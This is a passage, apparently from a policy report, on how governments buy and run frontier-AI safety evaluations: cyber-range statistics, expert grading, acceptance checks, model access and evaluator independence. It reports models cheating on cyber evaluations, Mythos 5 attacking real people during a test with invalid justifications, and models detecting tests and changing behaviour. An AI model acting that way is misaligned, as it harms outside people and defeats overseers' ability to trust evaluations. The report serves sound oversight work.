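The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a lot. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap at least as large as the one observed, 3 successes against 6 in ten runs each, would appear about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, and AISI reports stronger cyber results from it overall, but these twenty runs don't establish that. Evaluators would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%.

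More runs are surprisingly affordable. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which gives these figures for a model that succeeds 30% of the time:

| Runs | 95% interval | Model cost at $85 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% to 60% | $850 |
| 20 | 15% to 52% | $1,700 |
| 40 | 18% to 45% | $3,400 |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | $8,500 |

Newer models may cost more, and the figures exclude servers, but 100 runs would still cost less than 1% of what DSIT agreed to pay SpecterOps. After spending £1 million on a range, it makes little sense to limit its use to save a few thousand pounds. Time and machines are probably the tighter limits. A hundred simultaneous runs would need about 2,000 virtual machines, and a developer may offer a model for only two weeks. A sensible plan is ten runs for a first look and about 40 for any comparison that will be reported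 to ministers.

Showing that a model rarely succeeds takes even more runs. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 28%, which is not reassuring if attackers can keep trying. It would take 73 failures in a row to bring that upper limit down to 5%.

Evaluators can also save runs with a free tool, introduced in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, that stops repeating each task once its estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, found that the method removed 57% to 97% of planned trials across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. It works best on large sets of short tasks, where many results are obvious after a few tries. AISI's *Early Stopping* explains how to add such a rule to Inspect, so this saving is another practical benefit of requiring compatibility with Inspect.

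The intervals also depend on each run being a fresh attempt. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made on the same target. Unless the range is reset to a clean state after every run, a success may be partly due to progress made in an earlier run.

### When the range becomes too easy

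A model first completed the range "The Last Ones" about a year after the SpecterOps contract ended. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so success on them is little evidence of how a model would perform against a well-defended network. AISI now warns that ranges without defences will soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

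The published summary of the SpecterOps requirements doesn't mention defensive monitoring, though Ghanem had made it a high priority. The full specification may have included it, or AISI may have decided that a working range without defenders was enough to ask for in seven weeks. That would have been reasonable when the best models still didn't get past the early stages of the attack. AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges. A buyer can prepare for the same need by getting the source files, the right to change them and an agreed price for upgrades, since it may otherwise have to buy the whole network again.

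### Tests in chemistry and biology

Software can do most of the scoring on a cyber range, because it can check whether data left the database. A model's advice on a dangerous pathogen cannot be safely tested by following it, so someone with the right expertise has to judge whether it would work. For these evaluations, a government therefore needs to buy expert judgement.

AISI's early biology work included a £235,084 contract with FutureHouse, an American research organisation, for tests of models that can use scientific tools. DSIT said that only FutureHouse could supply them. In August 2024 DSIT advertised a larger project, worth £950,000 over 12 months with a possible six-month extension. The notice, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), listed three kinds of help: calibrating automated graders, supporting human uplift studies, and "compliance evaluations". It didn't define the last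 term, which probably means tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests. We could not find the winner's name.

To calibrate a grading model, evaluators have it mark a sample of answers that several experts also mark separately. They then compare how often the grader disagrees with the experts to how often the experts disagree with each other. If two biologists agree on 85 answers out of 100, a grader that agrees with each of them on 84 is doing about as well as a person could. A grader that agrees on only 60 needs a clearer marking scheme, and evaluators then need to test the revised version on answers that nobody used to improve it. Missing dangerous answers is worse than raising false alarms, because experts can review the alarms.

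In a separate purchase for chemistry, AISI asked a supplier to write questions and marking schemes, provide expert baselines and have experts grade answers. AISI would give detailed guidance for each deliverable, which is closer supervision than the published SpecterOps requirements suggest. This suits the subject, because officials can test a cyber task by running a solution to it but can't find a badly written biology question that way.

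Expert marking may be reaching a limit. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Experts can often recognise a good answer that they wouldn't have thought of, so marking should remain useful for longer than baselines do. But when a model proposes something unfamiliar, an expert may mark it wrong, and the test will understate what the model can do. A buyer can reduce this risk by having experts discuss disputed answers and by including harmless laboratory tasks whose results people can check.

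### Buying a human uplift study

Testing a model alone doesn't show whether a person could use its help. Human uplift studies test this, and AISI has bought them in several forms. The chemical and biological tender covered support with such studies, and Prolific supplied participants under its contract. DSIT gave RAND Europe a broader role, awarding it £692,955 to design and conduct a series of studies on cyber threats between January and October 2025 (DSIT, 2025). These were to measure how much a model helps people of varying ability.

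Buying the whole study makes sense if the institute has nobody who runs experiments on people. But the contractor then decides whether to compare people who have a model with people who have only a search engine or with people who have nothing, whether to recruit students or working professionals, and whether to give them an hour's training with the model or none. A study can find a large effect under one set of choices and almost none under another, so the government should settle them before the study starts. It should also agree on the main measure and the analysis in advance, so that nobody can choose the most striking result afterwards.

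A study with AISI's planned average of 200 participants, 100 in each group, has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to about 38%. It would usually miss a rise from 20% to 25%, which could be serious if many people were trying. A report of "no significant uplift" from a study this size should therefore give the largest effect the data could not rule out.

These contracts can also take longer to start than others awarded from the same supplier list. The RAND Europe studies began 153 days after bidding closed, the new puzzles after 103, the Hack The Box ranges after 90 and the SpecterOps range after 83. The others started after 12 to 56 days. A government that wants custom tests should allow three to five months between the close of bidding and the start of work.

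### Checks before accepting delivery

DSIT has not published a full acceptance test for any of these contracts. The checklist below combines its stated requirements with problems that appeared later. In July 2026, for example, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An automated grader can give cheating the same credit as an honest success, so a person needs to read some of the full records.

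| What to check | Cyber range | Chemistry or biology test |
|---|---|---|
| The task has an answer | Run the supplier's solution from start to finish on the buyer's own servers | Have a second group of experts answer the questions; drop any they can't agree on |
| There is no shortcut | Ask someone who did not build the range to look for ways to skip steps | See whether people can guess answers from the wording or find them online |
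| The grader works | Give it complete, partial and faked attacks, and read a sample of full records | Compare its marks with experts' marks on fresh answers |
| The baseline is real | Get the number of people, their experience and their times; list estimates separately | Get the same, with the rules on internet use and payment |
| The test is still secret | Get a list of every AI tool the supplier used and its logging settings | Do the same, and check where experts stored their drafts |
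| It runs without the supplier | Start the required number of copies in Inspect and confirm that each resets cleanly | Run it in Inspect with two different models |
| It stays contained | Try to reach the internet from inside the range, since AISI has had agents act against real organisations during a cyber test | Confirm that hazardous answers stay in approved storage |
| It is hard enough | Run the best available model; ask for changes if it usually finishes | Do the same; add harder questions if it scores near the top |
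| The buyer can change it | Get the source files and the right to edit them, and agree which scenarios the supplier may sell to developers | Get the questions, marking schemes and expert marks, with the same rights |

The buyer should put these checks in the specification, so that the supplier can price them, and make the last payment depend on them. Someone other than the official who managed the contract should carry them out. A test usually arrives shortly before a model does, so there may not be time for every check. If there isn't, the buyer should start by running the solution and giving the grader faked attempts. These two checks take a few days at most and catch the faults most likely to make a dangerous model look safe or a weak one look dangerous.

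## Getting access to models, and what happens when it is withheld

Even with a working test, a government may have no model to run it on, because the developer decides whether to give access, in what form and for how long. In September 2026 the UK had reason to think that the US government could influence those decisions too.

### What each kind of access allows

An institute's access to a model can be early without being deep, or the reverse. Testing before release leaves time to fix problems, but a model with all its safeguards on may refuse the tasks that matter most. With its safeguards off, the model will attempt those tasks, but if the institute gets this access only after release, the public may already be using the model.

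| Access | Tests it allows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Attempts to get round refusals; tests of finished products | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Early version | The same tests, in time for the developer to fix faults or delay release | Whether the final model will behave like the copy tested |
| Safeguards off | Full attempts at a cyber range; dangerous questions in biology and chemistry | How easily a member of the public could get the same help |
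| Reasoning and logs | Checks for cheating and for awareness of being tested; finding out why a model got stuck | Whether the written reasoning reflects what drove the model's behaviour |
| Internals and further training | Searches for hidden abilities; tests of what a criminal could achieve by retraining the model | What much of the internal data means |

Researchers call access to only a model's inputs and outputs "black-box", access to its internal calculations "white-box", and anything in between "grey-box". Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see things outside the model, such as training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. In January 2026 they found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products.

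Evaluators can still find serious faults in products that are already public. In 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that looked harmless until its staff combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The early access had helped CAISI's team understand how the system fitted together. OpenAI has a reason to present the partnership well, but giving this account also meant admitting the flaws.

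Tests of dangerous abilities usually need a version of the model with its safeguards off. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a new cyber range that imitates a research company's well-protected network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Because the safeguards were off, the results indicate what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

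Longer tests require longer access to the model. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so one copy of the range could complete about seven such runs in two weeks. The 40 runs recommended earlier for a reliable comparison would need about six copies running in parallel. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster, with a median of 15.4 hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for that model, which may be the time of its quickest run.

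A model's written reasoning can help explain behaviour that its commands alone would leave ambiguous. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. The model often treated the targets as part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, a contradiction that the commands alone would not have revealed. The researchers warn that invalid justifications can also make it harder to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

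White-box access allows the most accurate evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), because testers can use many more methods. It also carries the greatest risk for the developer, because someone who can see a model's internal signals, and how they would change during training, may be able to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting testers query them remotely, or by having testers work on its premises. Letting testers train the model further is especially useful when customers or criminals could do the same.

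Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that recent models can detect tests and change their behaviour, and that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this. An institute should therefore ask only for the access its test needs. A cyber range needs complete logs and a model with its safeguards off, but seldom the weights, and a developer will find the smaller request easier to accept.

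### Whether contractors get the model too

Public accounts of the Zero Energy test credit SpecterOps with helping AISI build the range but don't mention whether the firm's staff ever ran either model. The UK's other testing contracts leave the same uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. A government therefore can't look up whether AISI's agreement with a developer also covers AISI's contractors. System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, help only partly, because even when a card names an outside tester, readers still need to know who hired the tester and which version of the model it used.

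A firm can build a cyber range without running the unreleased model, but then it can't tell how hard the range will be for the newest models. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Giving SpecterOps access might not have prevented that, since AISI had access to new models and was still surprised by the result.

Other work is harder to do without access to the model. To improve elicitation, someone has to watch the model fail and then change its tools. Experts who mark the model's answers on dangerous biology have to see those answers, and participants in a human uplift study have to use the model themselves. An unreleased model would be hard to keep secret in a study with 200 participants, so most such studies will probably use released models.

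Before a government hires a contractor to evaluate a model, it should get the developer's written consent for the contractor to use the model. The consent could be limited to named people who work on the institute's own machines and may not keep copies. It should also exclude anyone working for a competing developer. If the developer refuses, the contractor can prepare its methods on another model and train the institute's staff to apply them.

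### The UK's voluntary agreements

AISI's voluntary agreements with developers give it no legal power to demand access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that creating such a power would take legislation. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark answered a parliamentary question about whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. She wrote that regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach suits an AI tool in a hospital better than an unreleased model, which nobody in Britain is using yet.

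The agreements have still sometimes worked well. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Early access also let ministers warn people outside the AI industry. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government wrote to business leaders about AISI's findings, which they could use to decide how quickly to fix their companies' systems. AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber attacks than any model it had assessed before, and estimated that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

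### American agreements and influence

CAISI also relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. By May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their agreements with it, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed their own, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary process" through which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime. Later that month OpenAI executives told reporters that no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

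The US government also has forms of leverage that the UK government lacks. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that the US government placed an export control order on Anthropic in June and that the company withdrew Mythos and Fable. Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. The request had no legal force, unlike the export control order, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor withdraw its most advanced models and had good reason to comply.

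By August the government was approving Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of early-access partners, according to two unnamed sources in a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House described participation as voluntary. CAISI's modest budget is therefore a poor guide to the US government's influence over who may test an American model.

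### The EU's legal powers

The European Commission can order a developer to provide access. Four articles of the AI Act matter most:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
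| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. The Commission can fine a developer simply for refusing access under Article 92. The fine could be up to €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, which is a stronger incentive than anything AISI can offer.

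Article 92 is better suited to investigations than to routine testing before release. The Commission can use it when the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks (harms that could affect the whole EU), particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Neither ground gives the Commission a standing right to test every new model a few weeks before launch. The Act covers models on the EU market, so a model offered only to American organisations would probably fall outside it.

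The depth of access is also open to argument. Article 92 mentions source code but not a version of the model with the safeguards off. The Commission could reasonably claim that "technical means" includes such a version, but a developer could challenge this.

These powers were only four months old at the start of December 2026. Before copying the EU's approach, a government should ask the AI Office whether it has used Article 92, how long it took to get access and what the developer provided.

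### The interruption in autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners, without giving AISI access. It was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the US had the model. Anthropic announced that access was limited to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to include partners abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

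The reason for the restriction is less certain. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not explained its decision to AISI.

AISI kept access to at least one American model that month. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in early September, as de Zoete's letter and a Cabinet Office spokesperson both confirmed.

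On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and the British government's public statement mentioned continuing cooperation without confirming or denying the request.

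The US official explained that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos in April and GPT-6 Astra in September, unless American testers had already finished testing both.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its position. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited discussions at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles III in Scotland. He described the result as an agreement to "retain" access. According to The Indian Express, ministers have never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

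Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. That matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it may not be how long AISI went without models. The White House could have made its request well before Politico learned of it. Nearly six weeks passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement, which did not name that model.

AISI's testing of Gemini 4 Argon is also weak evidence that its access had returned to normal. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, in The Indian Express, reports that Google was taking part in the American process for early access. Google had released Argon to selected cyber defenders on 30 September, so AISI was testing it before its wider release but after some outsiders had it.

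The Zero Energy results of 1 December are firmer evidence of access to OpenAI's models, since AISI ran two of them with safeguards off. The institute plans further tests with other companies' models but has not named them. Asking specifically about Anthropic's newest models would help show whether access has fully recovered.

The interruption probably affected AISI's cyber testing less than the headlines suggested, because AISI had already paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident with Mythos 5. It resumed most evaluation work only around 1 October, according to AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For much of September, it could not have run its highest-risk cyber tests on a new Anthropic model even if it had one. But if the reports are right, the models launched on 22 September may have reached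 customers without any British test of their biology risks or safeguards.

### Whether a legal power would have helped

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI after the US government asked it to wait, according to reports from September. This differs from the common worry that a developer will shut out a tester whose findings it dislikes. Because AISI had agreements with several companies, it could still test GPT-6 Astra. Those agreements would help much less if Washington made the same request of every American developer.

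The UK appears to have solved the problem quickly through diplomacy, but this may not work next time. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). A country with less influence in Washington, or without an institute as strong as AISI, could wait much longer.

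A British law requiring access would have given the companies a reason to resist an informal American request. It would also have let ministers penalise a developer that sold an untested model in the UK. And access would have depended less on personal relationships, which can weaken when a minister or director leaves.

Such a law would have done little about Mythos 5.1, though, because Anthropic wasn't offering the model to anyone in Britain. If the US had imposed another export control order like the one in June, a developer might have had to break either American or British law, and an American company would almost certainly have obeyed its own government.

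A legal order also can't guarantee good access. A developer can hand over a model late, with poor documentation and no help from its engineers, and still claim to have complied. Kalkar and colleagues warn that limits on information and time raise doubts about evaluators' methods and findings. A developer's engineers may also be less forthcoming when a regulator could use their answers to fine their employer.

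Events in April 2026 partly support this objection. AISI, with no legal powers, tested Mythos before any other government body outside the US. The Commission did not have the model, although the EU's duties for developers already applied. This shows that good relationships can secure access to a model before the law does, but it is not a fair test of the EU's approach, because the Commission's enforcement powers were still four months away.

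On balance, a law is more useful for guaranteeing a minimum, such as information about a model and a test when it goes on sale, while voluntary agreements are better for getting models early and with their safeguards off. A government with a large market should try to have both. One with a small market has less leverage over developers, because a company could choose not to sell there, and local hospitals and businesses would lose a product they wanted. Such a government will probably get more access by offering developers a test they find useful.

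The institute should have written terms of access that cover which versions it will receive, for how many weeks, whether contractors can use them, and how soon the developer must explain a decision to withhold one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar case for evaluators who work inside a developer, because clear rights make it harder for the company to restrict access halfway through a review. Countries that join another institute's tests should also check whether they will get the model directly or only through the institute in charge, a distinction that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws. Written terms wouldn't stop a foreign government from intervening, but they would make a change in access obvious sooner.

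### Testing models without permission

An institute that can't get early access can still buy access to released models. This is enough to test refusals, finished products and some safeguards, but the results come after the public has the model. Institutes also can't always buy access at launch to the models that worry governments most. Anthropic and Google first gave Mythos 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon only to selected partners, which left out any institute not in those groups.

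Open-weight models allow much deeper testing. An institute can run them on its own computers, remove their safeguards, train them further and examine their internals. It can give the same model to every contractor, and no developer can take back a downloaded copy. It can also try out a new test on an open model before a developer lends it a closed model for two weeks. The security review that the US government was planning in August covered only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

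The best open models, however, trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on the AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber tests. If capability doubles every four months, as AISI estimates, a model that is *L* months behind has 2^(−*L*/4) of the leading model's capability, which is 50% for a four-month lag and about 30% for a seven-month lag. An institute that tested only open models would therefore see roughly a third to a half of what the best closed models could do.

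This calculation is rough, because the lag and the doubling time come from different measurements. It also assumes smooth progress, but results on the Zero Energy test show that progress can be abrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the test every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. An institute with access to only the older model would have had little warning that the newer one could solve it.

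Governments need to test open models even if they have access to closed ones, because criminals can use open models. Open models are also the most practical place for a new institute to start, since it can build a team and publish useful results before any developer agrees to cooperate. Those results will help ministers understand what attackers can already do with open models, but they won't show whether an unreleased closed model is safe.

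## Keeping evaluators independent

Even a sound test can produce results a government can't trust if the evaluator isn't independent. An evaluator is independent if it controls what it tests, how it tests and what it publishes, and if neither the developer nor the paying client can put pressure on those decisions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* adds that an evaluator must be able to repeat its tests and keep working from one model to the next. For example, a non-profit that can publish whatever it likes but runs its tests on free computing credits from a developer could lose its whole programme when the credits expire.

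Government contractors never fully meet this definition, because the government usually chooses the models and risks they test. This is reasonable, since the public pays for the work. But if officials also dictate the methods and edit the conclusions, the contractor provides labour rather than an independent judgement.

### How evaluators lose independence

When a developer chooses and pays its own evaluators, they have a reason to be lenient so that it hires them again. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

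A developer can distort results by commissioning several evaluations and publishing only the most favourable, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each have an 80% chance of finding a dangerous fault. If the developer hires one of them, there is a 20% chance that the published report misses the fault. If it hires all three and publishes the most favourable report, that chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³), because only one evaluator has to miss it. The real figure would be lower, because evaluators who use similar tests tend to miss the same faults. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would remove most of the advantage.

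A contractor can also sell to both the evaluator and the companies being evaluated. SpecterOps, which built cyber ranges for AISI, now markets such ranges to AI companies. Its *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* advertises a "neutral, independently operated proving ground" with dozens of ready-made scenarios, and includes AISI's thanks to the firm. Nothing suggests that SpecterOps has misused its work for AISI, and a developer that buys a good range may find a problem before AISI does. But a developer could practise on a scenario that resembles AISI's. The firm also now has a commercial reason not to embarrass developers, and AISI has publicly vouched for a supplier whose work it has to judge.

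Faculty's position is more awkward. AISI hired the firm in 2024 to study attacks on model safeguards. Faculty is now part of the consulting company Accenture, and in September 2026 Anthropic chose it to lead evaluations inside Anthropic. Under one of its AISI contracts, Faculty may reuse what it develops unless AISI reasonably objects, so it could use methods it built for AISI in its work for Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. It is unclear whether Faculty still works for AISI, so the two roles may not have overlapped.

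Staff also move between evaluators and developers. AISI hires many specialists for 24 months, and some will want to work for a developer afterwards. A founder of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies, used to lead policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Critics have also questioned the independence of METR, the non-profit that advised the UK taskforce under its earlier name, ARC Evals, because of its links with people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

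These ties can matter even when nobody is hoping for a job. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about which AI risks are important. Two groups with the same training may look for the same dangers and miss the same ones. But a government that excluded everyone who had worked at a developer would lose most of the people who know how these models are built.

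Fear of losing access is harder to document, because an evaluator who softens a finding leaves no record of the stronger version. The incentive is clear, though, since an evaluator's reputation may depend on testing models before release, and the developer can invite someone else next time. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets developers engage assessors at the times and depths they judge most useful. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. An evaluator that only checks the developer's claims lets the developer decide what to examine. AISI faces the same pressure as private evaluators, because developers give it access voluntarily too.

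Finally, a contract can limit what an evaluator publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar the evaluator from including confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Developers have legitimate secrets, but the details of how a developer monitors a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the monitoring doesn't work.

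### Remedies and their costs

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and Brundage and colleagues want it to be mandatory for financial relationships. Officials should ask what share of an evaluator's income comes from each developer. A list of clients alone is not much help, because a firm that earns 2% of its income from a developer is under much less pressure than one that earns 60%. DSIT's award notices don't give these shares, so outsiders can't judge how far AISI's contractors depend on developers.

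Banning evaluators from assessing their own clients removes a conflict of interest that disclosure would only reveal. Since 2002, American law has barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues would likewise stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to developers they assess. If this would exclude too many suppliers, a government can soften the ban by applying it to each developer separately. A firm that works for Google could then still test an OpenAI model, although it would have an interest in making its client's competitor look bad.

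Pooled funding lets developers pay without choosing who tests them. In Kalkar and colleagues' version, the law would require companies to pay fees into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would select and pay the evaluators. Part of the money would be reserved for repeating disputed tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat. American drug companies already pay fees that support the regulator's review of their products. A proposal in Tech Policy Press takes a similar lesson from TÜV, the German system of independent product testing.

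The fund needs legal force to work. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, initially of $130 million over six years, to pay for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, but the board still relies on the company for more money. Developers could likewise refuse to replenish a voluntary evaluation fund after an unwelcome report.

Rotation (changing the evaluator every few years) stops one firm from becoming too comfortable with a developer and gives a new firm the chance to find what the last one missed. But the government loses the outgoing firm's experience. A government that owns the tests could keep them when it changes the firm that runs them.

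For individuals, the equivalent is a cooling-off period between jobs, which Brundage and colleagues recommend in both directions. Few people on a two-year contract would accept six unpaid months afterwards, so the government would probably have to pay them. At AISI's level 5, where a post costs about £143,700 a year, six months' paid leave would add about £72,000, or 25% of the cost of a two-year appointment. That would be expensive for a whole team but affordable for the few people who see the most sensitive results.

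Software can hide test questions from the developer. In a pilot that AVERI ran with Google, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. According to MINT Research, three Google DeepMind employees wrote that this would matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. An evaluator that can hide its questions risks less by testing the same developer again, though the method doesn't give it any right to publish the answers.

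### The AEF-1 conditions

Evaluators have written some of these remedies into a common standard, AEF-1 (Stosz and colleagues). The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, issued it on 4 December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI and the Collective Intelligence Project among the forum's eight founding members, and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies each part.

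| Area | What AEF-1 asks for | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | At least open-ended questioning of the model, ideally access to its internals; enough computing power and time to explore | Requests a near-final version and one without safety filters or safety training; reports any shortfall |
| Conflicts of interest | Nobody evaluates a company in which they or their immediate family directly hold shares | Accepts payment for costs from some companies; refuses any payment that depends on results; discloses both |
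| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of results | Shows developers its report in advance so that they can identify confidential business information |
| Transparency | Readers can understand the methods and results | Publishes the tests, tools, settings and period of access |
| Sensitive information | The evaluator protects dangerous or proprietary details | Lets no developer redact a result because it is unfavourable; states whether redactions affect the conclusions |

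AEF-1 allows some payment by developers, as SecureBio's practice shows. This is realistic for small organisations, but an evaluator whose work meets the standard may still hope for more business from the developer. AEF-1 also does not help an evaluator that no developer invites. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that the standard assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing.

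Compliance with AEF-1 is voluntary, and evaluators largely report on themselves. A government can easily fix this by writing AEF-1's conditions into its contracts and asking for evidence. Several likely bidders helped write AEF-1, so they would find it hard to argue that its conditions are unreasonable.

### Assurance levels

Independence protects an evaluator's judgement, but the evaluator may still rely on what a developer chose to show. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this reliance visible.

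AAL-1, which the researchers recommend as a baseline for frontier AI, matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2, the researchers' near-term goal for the leading developers, requires the auditor to see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

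The scale helps a minister because two reports can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. At AAL-1, "We found no dangerous capability" may mean that the tests found none in the version the developer supplied. The company could still be using a different version internally. AISI's work would be easier to interpret if each published result stated a level, or at least listed what AISI took on trust.

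Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that sell or perform assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from wider demand for audits. This interest is a reason to read the recommendation about demand sceptically, but it doesn't affect the distinction between what an auditor checked and what the company told the auditor.

### Private verifiers under American law

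Several American states want to license or require private evaluators instead of relying on a public institute. An independent verification organisation is a private body that a public authority licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues summarised the laws and bills in October 2026, but the legal texts are the better source for anyone drafting similar rules.

| Measure | Status | What is mandatory | When |
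|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State designation for organisations that want to be verifiers; no developer has to use one | By 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors register with the state | By 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers commission a yearly independent audit | From 1 January 2028 |
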